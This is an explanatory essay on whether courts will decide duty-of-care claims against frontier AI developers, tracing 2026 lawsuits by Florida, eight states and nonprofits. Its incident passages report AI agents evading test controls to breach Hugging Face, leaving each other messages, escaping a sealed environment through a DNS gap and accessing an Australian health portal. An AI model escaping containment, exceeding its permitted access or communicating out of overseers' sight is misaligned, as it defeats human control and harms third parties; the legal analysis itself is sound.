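# Will Courts Decide Duty-of-Care Claims over Catastrophic Risk from AI Development?

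## What is a duty-of-care claim over catastrophic AI risk?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain other people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. A person injured because someone breached this duty can sue for negligence, the most familiar claim in tort law, which is the branch of civil law that deals with wrongful injury. A duty-of-care claim over catastrophic AI risk applies this old idea to a new kind of defendant, the frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The plaintiff argues that the company acts unlawfully by exposing the public to a risk of mass deaths, vast economic loss, or even human extinction.

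American courts received several versions of this argument in 2026. In November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to block further development of the most advanced models, while Florida and a separate group of eight states have sued OpenAI alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, rather than on negligence. But their grievance is much the same, that developers take less care than the danger warrants, and negligence is the most direct legal form of that complaint.

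### The elements of negligence

A negligence plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In an example from LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an online textbook chapter, a driver named Kevin has put off repairing faulty brakes for years because he is short of money. He fails to stop at an intersection and hits an ambulance, and the patient inside dies. Kevin owed a duty to everyone else on the road. He breached it by driving a car he had not kept safe, the breach caused the collision, and the death is the damage. His lack of money does not excuse him, because the standard is what a reasonable driver would have done.

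The patient was in the ambulance only because another driver, David, had hit her shortly before. Whether David is also liable for her death is a question of proximate cause, the part of causation that concerns whether a harm is closely enough connected to the original wrong to hold the wrongdoer liable for it. The same question comes up when a criminal misuses an AI model that someone else built.

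Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), thought it plausible that a company would be liable under existing law if its researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm to test the model's abilities, and the worm escaped the test environment and damaged machines around the world. A milder event of this general kind took place in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

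Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in. On duty, it would cite the general rule that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who state the rule this way, add that there is little if any case law applying it to developers of general-purpose models. On breach, Hugging Face could point out that one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the wider problem, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI could answer that the signs look clearer in hindsight. Causation would be fairly easy to show, since OpenAI itself traced the break-in to its models, though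 it might argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security should reduce what it pays. Hugging Face's case would be weakest on damage, because the agents obtained limited private data and nobody was hurt.

Reasonable care can require more than an industry's common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach even though going without one was common at the time, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. By that reasoning, a frontier developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals test their models no better. The plaintiff would still have to name the precaution that a careful developer would have taken, and show that it would have prevented the harm. Naming one is harder for AI than for the tugboat,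 because nobody has yet found a precaution as simple as a radio for a model whose makers only partly understand how it works.

### Why developers' conduct is the target

Negligence plaintiffs often struggle to prove that the defendant should have foreseen the danger, but here the defendants have described it themselves. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models, without sufficient safeguards, can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded that the incident had done minimal economic damage but argued that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned with its makers' intentions, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers,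 at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

His other worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies had warned of the same thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that month of growing cyber, biological and nuclear risks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by mid-September the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed slower development.

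Much of this danger arises before any customer uses a product. Kierans and colleagues point out that a system may escape control, or a thief may steal it, while it is still in development. The July incident supports this, since the model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally. Plaintiffs therefore focus on training and testing rather than the sale, which is the usual focus of a product suit.

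These statements are strong evidence that harm was foreseeable, but they are not admissions of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues had expected companies' own acknowledgements to help plaintiffs show foreseeability, at least where the harm comes from misuse. When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it tied the warning to systems that lack enough safeguards and oversight, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. Companies going public commonly list many risks, partly to protect themselves from later suits by investors.

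The developers also have a defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim is awkward in court because, if the size of the danger depends on developers' choices, a judge may well ask whether they chose with reasonable care.

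### What plaintiffs can ask for, and who they are

In most negligence suits, the plaintiff seeks damages, meaning money to compensate for harm that has already happened. Damages work well enough for smaller AI accidents, and the prospect of paying them may make a company more careful, but they work badly for catastrophes. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue. Even after a catastrophe that people survive, a company can pay only what it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability gives it no financial reason to guard against losses beyond its own worth. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

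A plaintiff who wants to act before the harm occurs can seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction may be preliminary, lasting only while the case is pending, or permanent. But harm is the fourth element of negligence, and because it has not happened yet, the plaintiff must persuade a judge to act on a threat. Civil courts ordinarily apply a standard of "more likely than not". National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* notes that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That is a very high chance of disaster, but it is well below half. The claim's success therefore depends largely on whether the plaintiff has to prove that the disaster will probably happen or only that the danger exists.

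A plaintiff may also sue a government, instead of the developers, for failing to protect people from them. Climate litigation is the model for such claims. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. American law is much less favorable to these claims, because the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private violence. The American AI suits of 2026 name companies as defendants.

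Who brings the claim also matters. A private plaintiff, whether a person or an organisation, usually needs standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. To show this, the nonprofits in San Francisco say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms from the companies' models. A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, sues on the public's behalf, often under a statute that authorises the suit, so the personal stake is less of an obstacle. Attorneys general can commonly seek civil penalties as well. They are also politicians or politicians' appointees, and a successor can settle or drop a predecessor's case.

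### How a case can end without an answer

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for relief (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). The defendant commonly responds with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. To rule on it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the court has the power to hear the dispute and whether the law would entitle the plaintiff to any relief.

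Claims over catastrophic risk are most vulnerable at this stage. The judge may find that the plaintiff lacks standing, that the matter belongs to elected government, or that a federal statute overrides the state law behind the claim. Any of these findings ends the case before anyone has examined whether the developer was careful. The judge may also rule that the developer owed no duty. Because the judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty exists, this ruling can also come before any evidence is presented, but it decides a point of law that later plaintiffs will have to address.

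If the complaint survives, the parties enter discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. An AI developer might have to disclose internal test results and staff messages about safety, which gives it a strong reason to settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. A settlement may change what a company does, but it sets no precedent. A case can also become moot, meaning nothing remains for the court to decide. After Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models. Courts are wary of a defendant who stops only while the suit is running, so such a pause would not necessarily end a case.

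At trial, a jury usually decides whether a defendant in a damages suit took reasonable care, while a judge alone normally decides whether to grant an injunction. The losing side can then appeal, and the appeal judges review the legal rulings without hearing the witnesses again. This process often takes several years and sometimes decades, which is slow for a technology whose makers talk in terms of six to twelve months. However, a higher court may have to consider an AI claim long before any trial, because the losing side can generally appeal at once when a judge grants or refuses a preliminary injunction.

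An apex court is the highest court in a legal system, and most apex courts choose the bulk of their cases. The US Supreme Court takes a case if four of its nine justices vote to hear it. It received 3,856 filings in its 2024 Term and heard argument in 73 cases, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The odds for a large AI case would be a little better than those figures suggest, because 2,527 of the filings came from people who asked to proceed without paying the fee. But even if all 73 argued cases had come from the 1,329 paid filings, the court would have heard about one in eighteen of them.

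The justices also prefer questions on which lower courts have disagreed, and the first AI case to reach them may not raise one. A state-law suit like the one in San Francisco would go up through California's courts, and the US Supreme Court could review it only on a point of federal law. The UK Supreme Court looks for a point of law of general public importance, while the Dutch Supreme Court requires no permission to appeal in most civil cases but can dismiss an appeal with hardly any reasons.

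When the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, the lower court's ruling stands, and the justices express no view on whether it was right. A developer could therefore defeat a catastrophic-risk claim for good without any top court having considered it.

### The question in four parts

Whether courts will adjudicate these claims, meaning decide them on their merits, involves several questions. Will a court hear the claim, or dismiss it because the plaintiff lacks standing or because the matter belongs to elected government? Will it recognise that the developer owes a duty to this plaintiff or, in a nuisance or unfair-competition suit, that the law treats the conduct as a wrong of that kind? Will it find that the developer breached the duty? Will it grant a remedy that addresses the risk?

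A court that examines the evidence and rules on whether a developer took reasonable care has decided the duty-of-care claim, whichever side wins. A plaintiff who wants to halt the training of a model needs more than a decision, because the court must rule in the plaintiff's favor on every question. Even a finding of breach does not guarantee an order to stop. A judge could hold that a company failed to take reasonable care, award damages to those it had already harmed, and still refuse to stop its research.

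## Which lawsuits have asked courts to restrain AI development?

Florida, a group of eight states and a coalition of nonprofits have each asked judges to limit what AI developers may build. They did so in part because the federal government had not acted. Hindustan Times reported that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation for fear of falling behind China. Even in Florida's case, the oldest, the judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November 2026.

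The states began with what ChatGPT has done to its users and then asked for limits on future models as well, while the nonprofits' suit is about future models from the start. The difference matters because judges normally fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, and a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager is a different wrong from training a dangerous new model.

### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. Prosecutors had already reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University in April 2025, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The defendants are five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Florida wants to hold personally liable.

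The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten legal claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of the allegations concern harm that has already happened. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman which evenings the student union was busy and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate his pistol. It also blames the chatbot for suicides, for teenagers' dependence on it and for weakening users' ability to think for themselves. OpenAI had already denied responsibility for the shooting, calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop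 OpenAI model development*.

In its negligence count, Florida argues that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty of care as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the state. It says the company breached that duty by failing to design a safe product, test it properly or warn people about it. In its gross negligence count, the state claims that OpenAI owes it a heightened duty because of the danger of addiction, cognitive decline, suicide and violence. Neither count lists a catastrophe among the harms. A ruling on them could settle whether OpenAI owes care to ChatGPT's users and the people those users hurt, without settling whether it owes care to a public threatened by some future model. Private suits over the same kinds of injury might produce such a ruling sooner. The widow of one of the Florida State victims, for example, sued in federal court in May.

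Florida does raise extinction in its defective design count, where it argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. It cites the defendants' own view that the technology could wipe out humanity, then moves on to dangers it calls more immediate. Elsewhere it quotes Altman's remark in a 2015 interview that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He said this about six months before OpenAI announced its founding. The remark shows that he was aware of the danger early, but it is weak evidence about any model the company has built since.

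Florida's more useful allegation about catastrophic risk is that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against human interests. The complaint alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware, and that OpenAI later dissolved it. A negligence plaintiff must identify a precaution the defendant should have taken, and OpenAI may have identified one itself by making this promise. But Florida would also have to show that keeping the promise would have prevented some harm, and none of the deaths in the complaint came from an AI system escaping control.

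The allegations about GPT-4o, released in 2024, are a more ordinary kind of negligence evidence. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a rival Google release, that it squeezed months of safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida connects this haste to particular victims, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used GPT-4o and killed himself.

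Many of these allegations come from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article published in April 2026. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they expect to prove later. Such allegations are enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but Florida would need documents and witnesses to win an injunction that OpenAI contests.

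In June, Florida asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and permanent orders against the practices described in its complaint. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and if a court counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion. Florida did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

### To federal court and back

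A defendant can move a case from state to federal court if the claim arises under federal law, and OpenAI tried to do this with Florida's lawsuit. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). OpenAI could try because one of Florida's consumer protection counts alleges that the company broke a federal statute on children's online privacy, and that this is an unfair practice under state law. Florida had anticipated the move and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claim.

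Cannon sent the case back to state court. She held that a state consumer claim does not become federal merely because it relies on a breach of federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a narrow doctrine under which federal law takes over a field so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court, arguing that federal law overrides the state law Florida relies on.

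The ruling decided only which courts will handle the claims about AI. A Florida trial judge will rule on them, and Florida's appeal courts will review the result.

### The September motion

On 28 September Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, requesting six orders. The broadest would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and a third party's approval. The other five concern ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to stop offering it to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without proper notice, describing it as safe or accurate, giving it false human attributes, and designing it to prolong conversations.

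Uthmeier's main argument is that OpenAI had asked for this. Altman and other executives had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for companies to manage alone. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Uthmeier wrote, and he offered to do so. He also invited Altman to join the request. The argument overstates what the company wanted, since a company can sincerely support industry-wide limits and still object to being singled out. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company favours policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company".

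A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction must normally show, among other things, that it will suffer irreparable harm without one. Florida argues that under its consumer protection statute the attorney general needs to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, meaning that the state will probably win, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. If the judge agrees, Florida could get an injunction without proving that a catastrophe is imminent or even likely.

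Florida would still have to show that the statute covers model training. The statute applies to conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. Training a model inside a company is not obviously any of these, so the July break-in at Hugging Face, which mainly involved an internal model, may be the hardest event to bring under the statute's text. Florida can reply that a company has to develop a product before offering it. Its June complaint slightly supports this argument because it lists designing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice.

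The item on inadequate testing may also help with the gap between the complaint and the motion. Judges are reluctant to grant temporary relief that the final judgment could not include, and the complaint does not mention halting development. Florida did ask for a permanent order against the unfair practices it listed, and it could argue that a ban on models without outside approval is one way to prevent inadequate testing. That argument is a stretch, since the complaint is about a chatbot that the public already uses. Amending the complaint would be safer.

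The injunction provision Florida cites also raises a territorial problem. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision is effective throughout the state, while OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. A later section covers whether a Florida judge could control research in California, which is partly a question about remedies.

### OpenAI's pause in training

Three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with outside tools. During training, an agent that was supposed to be working in a sealed environment had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The pause was OpenAI's second in less than three months.

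Both sides can use OpenAI's pause. Florida can cite it as evidence that the danger is real and that stopping is feasible. It also makes it harder for any developer to argue in court that a pause is infeasible, though one company suspending work on its best models is very different from a whole industry stopping. OpenAI can say that it acted responsibly without an order and does not need one. The timing helps the company somewhat, because it stopped before Florida asked the court to make it stop, although the lawsuit was already four months old.

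OpenAI's pause does not give Florida what it wants. The pause covers only the company's most capable models, while the order Florida seeks would apply to any model. Pusateri said training would resume when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision with the company, but Florida wants an independent party to decide. Still, a judge who would rather avoid the issue could treat the pause as a reason not to hurry, since an emergency order is harder to justify while the work has stopped.

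### The eight states' demand about self-improving models

On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and, according to Hindustan Times, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

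This demand is narrower than Florida's, which covers every model, because it is aimed at recursive self-improvement, but a judge would find it much harder to apply. A judge could easily determine whether an independent party has approved a model, but how to tell whether a model is aligned with human values is an open research problem, and people also disagree about the values. If "ensure" means guarantee, no developer could meet the condition today, and the order would amount to a ban. The judge would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement, since an engineer who uses an AI model to find a bug in the code for the next one is arguably already doing a small amount of it.

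The link between the injury and the remedy is even weaker than in Florida's case. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to self-harm without improving itself. The states could prove every such allegation and still fail to get this order, because the evidence would be irrelevant to it. Their best answer is probably that a company that was careless with a chatbot cannot be trusted with something more powerful. Judges consider a defendant's record, but mostly to predict whether the defendant will repeat the same kind of wrong.

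Filing in several courts does give the states one advantage, because they would gain a great deal from persuading a single judge to grant the order, while OpenAI has to persuade every judge to refuse it. The courts may also disagree, which would make review by a higher court more likely.

Governments can also press developers to change without going to court. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canadian regulators called on OpenAI to change how it handles threats of violence. The company had reportedly flagged the suspect's account in 2025 without telling the police. Engadget reports that OpenAI then agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement. This was quicker than a lawsuit, but it concerned the reporting of dangerous users and did not restrict model development.

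### The nonprofits' suit

The third case is the most direct attempt to stop frontier development. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Existing products would stay on the market. The halt would last until safety measures catch up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. A long pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but someone would have to decide when safety measures had caught up.

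The groups allege, in the language of public nuisance, that the companies break California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers. The reference to computers looks deliberate, because it gives the plaintiffs a harm that has already occurred. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the groups accused the companies of building systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The cyberattack accusation will be much easier to prove, because AI agents have broken into computer systems but nobody has yet died in an AI-made epidemic.

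The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). This contradicts Amodei's claim that the right choices could make the risks very small. A trial could usefully examine the disagreement, but the case may never reach trial.

Suing five companies together addresses one of OpenAI's complaints about Florida, because an order would also bind OpenAI's main American rivals. But it also means the plaintiffs must fight five sets of lawyers. A court would normally want evidence against each company before restraining it, and the warnings and incidents do not involve all five equally. Meta, for instance, could argue that it should not have to stop because of what an OpenAI agent did.

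When the suit was filed, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. The filing came just after elections that gave Democrats control of Congress, and many of the winners had called for AI regulation. The companies may well argue that Congress, not the court, should decide the matter, and they can now add that Congress might act.

### Warnings and incidents as evidence

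Florida and the nonprofits base their claims about catastrophe on what people inside the companies have said and what AI agents have done.

The strongest statement in Florida's motion comes from Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. In September he wrote of "a meaningful risk" that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and he thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was writing about the defendant and the present, and he came close to calling the company's precautions inadequate. Altman's speech to the UN Security Council that month may be almost as valuable. He said OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that they would stay under human control. Florida can offer this as a standard of care in the chief executive's own words, though OpenAI could reply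 that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires.

Other statements are weaker evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "broader interventions are required", which could mean new legislation as easily as an injunction. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is a defendant in San Francisco, said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilization, but he was talking about the technology in general. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Courts generally let a plaintiff use the words of a company's current leaders against it, but Coxon had already left OpenAI when he wrote his post, so Florida might have to call him as a witness. His testimony could be more valuable than the post if he can describe what he saw at OpenAI.

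OpenAI has published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody needs to argue about whether it happened. The other episodes are less well documented. Florida's motion refers to an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department system, a portal for Medicare statistics. None of the six reports on misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published in September dealt with that episode. Accounts differ on whether AI systems got into American government websites. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* refers to attempted hacks, whereas Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, refers to AI systems that infiltrated the sites. The difference would matter in court, because a failed attack shows that a model behaved badly but some defence worked, while a successful one shows that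 the defences failed too.

Uthmeier also cited reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were. Some may have been as trivial as a blocked attempt to open a web page. The companies have the records, and discovery could reveal the incidents' severity.

The incidents fill a gap in the states' cases. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and the lapse that led to OpenAI's pause happened during training, so both bear on how the company develops models, unlike ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers. They also make it harder to dismiss the executives' warnings as science fiction. But the damage was small, and it fell on a technology company and a foreign government, neither of which is suing here. A plaintiff still needs someone to explain how a similar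 failure in a stronger model could hurt millions of people. The nonprofits can quote Amodei, who made that argument about the Hugging Face incident and whose company they are suing. Florida is suing only OpenAI, which could dismiss his view as a competitor's opinion, so the state would be wise to find its own expert.

### The suit over an alleged agreement to slow down

Developers also risk being sued for slowing down. Another suit alleges that they unlawfully agreed with one another to do so. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less, and good intentions are not usually a defence.

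The big laboratories' public support for slower development does not by itself prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately, even after reading each other's essays. The plaintiff would need evidence that they had made commitments to one another. OpenAI's pause looks safe from such a claim because the company had its own reason to stop and made no public promise that depended on its rivals.

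The accusation gives developers a reason to prefer a court order to a voluntary arrangement. A company that stops because a judge ordered it to has not conspired with anyone. A settlement is riskier, because if the five defendants in San Francisco ended the nonprofits' suit by jointly promising to hold back their next models, that promise might be the agreement the other plaintiff needs to prove.

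## Do AI developers owe the public a duty of care?

Florida's negligence counts against OpenAI concern ChatGPT's users and the people those users hurt. A claim over catastrophic risk has to extend much further, to people who may never use a model or hear of the company that trained it. Developers probably already owe these people a duty of care for physical injury, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. That rule makes no exception for new technology. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers already. The 2024 article by van der Merwe and colleagues took the same view, but Ramakrishnan co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

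Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, the law on defective goods, which applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. A model could cause harm before then if it escapes from a test, if a thief steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if its developer gives a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there. In each case, Ramakrishnan argues, negligence law could make a careless developer pay for the resulting deaths.

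His precedent for the stolen model is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief who might use it to kill. The man who died had no connection to the laboratory, just as most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the developer. Florida's trial judges must follow that decision, so it may matter in the state's own case. OpenAI would answer that anthrax is dangerous by nature, while most of what a model can do is harmless.

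### Crime, lost money and too many plaintiffs

Courts hesitate to hold a defendant liable when a criminal does the harm. Under the modern approach, a third party's crime relieves the defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and AI developers' own warnings make misuse easy to foresee. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability nebulous in practice. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought this liability would be bad for society. Similarly, car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences.

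Whether a developer owes a duty depends largely on what the model did for the criminal. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer, because the same lessons help thousands of honest students. A model that designs a pathogen for anyone who asks has far fewer innocent users, and the missing safeguard is more obvious. A court could recognise a duty in the second case but not the first, though states may well draw the line differently.

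Negligence law gives much less protection against harm that is purely economic or emotional. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for the customers they lost when a gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for about four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. If the businesses could sue, their suppliers and landlords might sue too, and the court saw no sensible way to limit who could recover.

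Under this rule, negligence law would not cover a large part of the losses from many AI catastrophes. Suppose a swarm of agents took over much of the internet, as Amodei fears. The family of a hospital patient who died when equipment failed would have a claim. A shop that could not take payments for a month probably would not, and losses like the shop's might make up most of the hundreds of billions of dollars lost. Ramakrishnan notes that the rule might also complicate claims by a bank's customers if a criminal used a model to rob them. He wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer while acting as a sales agent. That would change the law, and a judge could easily leave the change to the legislature.

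A large number of victims can be a problem for plaintiffs even when the harm is physical. Judges sometimes limit liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", according to van der Merwe and colleagues. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), California's top court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to workers' households, who breathed in fibres from the workers' clothes. But in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), it refused to make employers liable when workers caught COVID-19 and infected their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the court feared the burden on businesses and on the courts themselves. A developer whose AI helped to make the pathogen behind an epidemic would cite *Kuciemba*. The plaintiffs could reply that the employer in that case had not helped to make the virus.

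### California's test and the Gilead decision

California's test for duty matters more than most states' because four of the five companies in the nonprofits' suit have their headquarters there. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's Supreme Court listed the considerations that can justify an exception. Duty is therefore the default, and a developer has to persuade the judge to exempt a whole category of conduct.

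Gilead Sciences, a drug company, did so in August 2026. It sold an HIV drug that could damage the kidneys and bones, and in 2004 it stopped work on an alternative. Patients allege that Gilead knew the alternative was safer and wanted to protect sales of the existing drug until its patent ran out. Gilead resumed work in 2010 and won approval for the new drug in 2015. An estimated 24,000 patients sued over the delay and lost by six votes to one, according to Word & Brown's *California’s Highest Court Rules For Gilead In ‘Duty To Innovate’ Case* (2026). Groban (2026) wrote for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that a drug maker owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to develop a safer one.

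The patients had conceded that the old drug was not defective, which makes their case weaker than one about a dangerous model. But the ruling threatens any claim that a developer chose the wrong research priorities. Florida's allegation that OpenAI withheld promised computing power from its safety team resembles such a claim. Florida law governs that case, so the ruling would not bind the judge, but OpenAI could still use the same reasoning.

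Foreseeability is the most important of the *Rowland* factors. The judge asks whether the category of conduct could foreseeably cause harm, given the information available at the time. Gilead had tried the new drug on only 20 people for two weeks, and Groban reasoned that no drug maker could know from such early trials that a drug was safer, or foresee that shelving it would hurt anyone. A developer could similarly argue that nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, but the comparison is weak. Gilead was uncertain about the benefits of a drug that patients were not yet taking, whereas AI developers have publicly predicted the harm their own work might do. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, it would be hard to call an escape from testing unforeseeable. It would be easier to call extinction unforeseeable, because the prediction depends on arguments about systems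 that do not exist yet.

The next factor, the certainty that the plaintiff suffered injury, mostly screens out emotional harm that is hard to verify. The family of someone who died in an AI disaster would satisfy it easily, but a plaintiff who sues before a disaster has no such injury to show.

Judges also consider how closely the conduct is connected to the injury. In Gilead's case, later clinical trials, the federal drug regulator and each patient's doctor all stood between the two, and Groban thought the connection too remote. No such steps come between a developer's conduct and the injury when an agent breaks out of a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. Misuse involves at least one more person, but an intervening act counts against the plaintiff only if it is independent of the defendant's negligence. A crime is hardly independent if the developer was negligent because it left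 out a safeguard against criminals. Loss of control over a series of increasingly capable models would be the most remote, because many people, including rivals and governments, would have chances to intervene.

Moral blame requires more than ordinary carelessness. Groban's examples include knowing of a hidden danger and failing to take reasonable measures, profiting from a risk one has created, and having more control over the risk than the people exposed to it. Frontier developers fit this description well. They would respond that the danger was never hidden because they warned everyone, and that the court refused to treat the pursuit of profit as blameworthy in itself. The court also looks for a reasonable step the defendant could have taken to avert the harm. Suspending the tests at OpenAI after the first warnings would have been such a step, but no one can yet make a model's values reliably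 safe.

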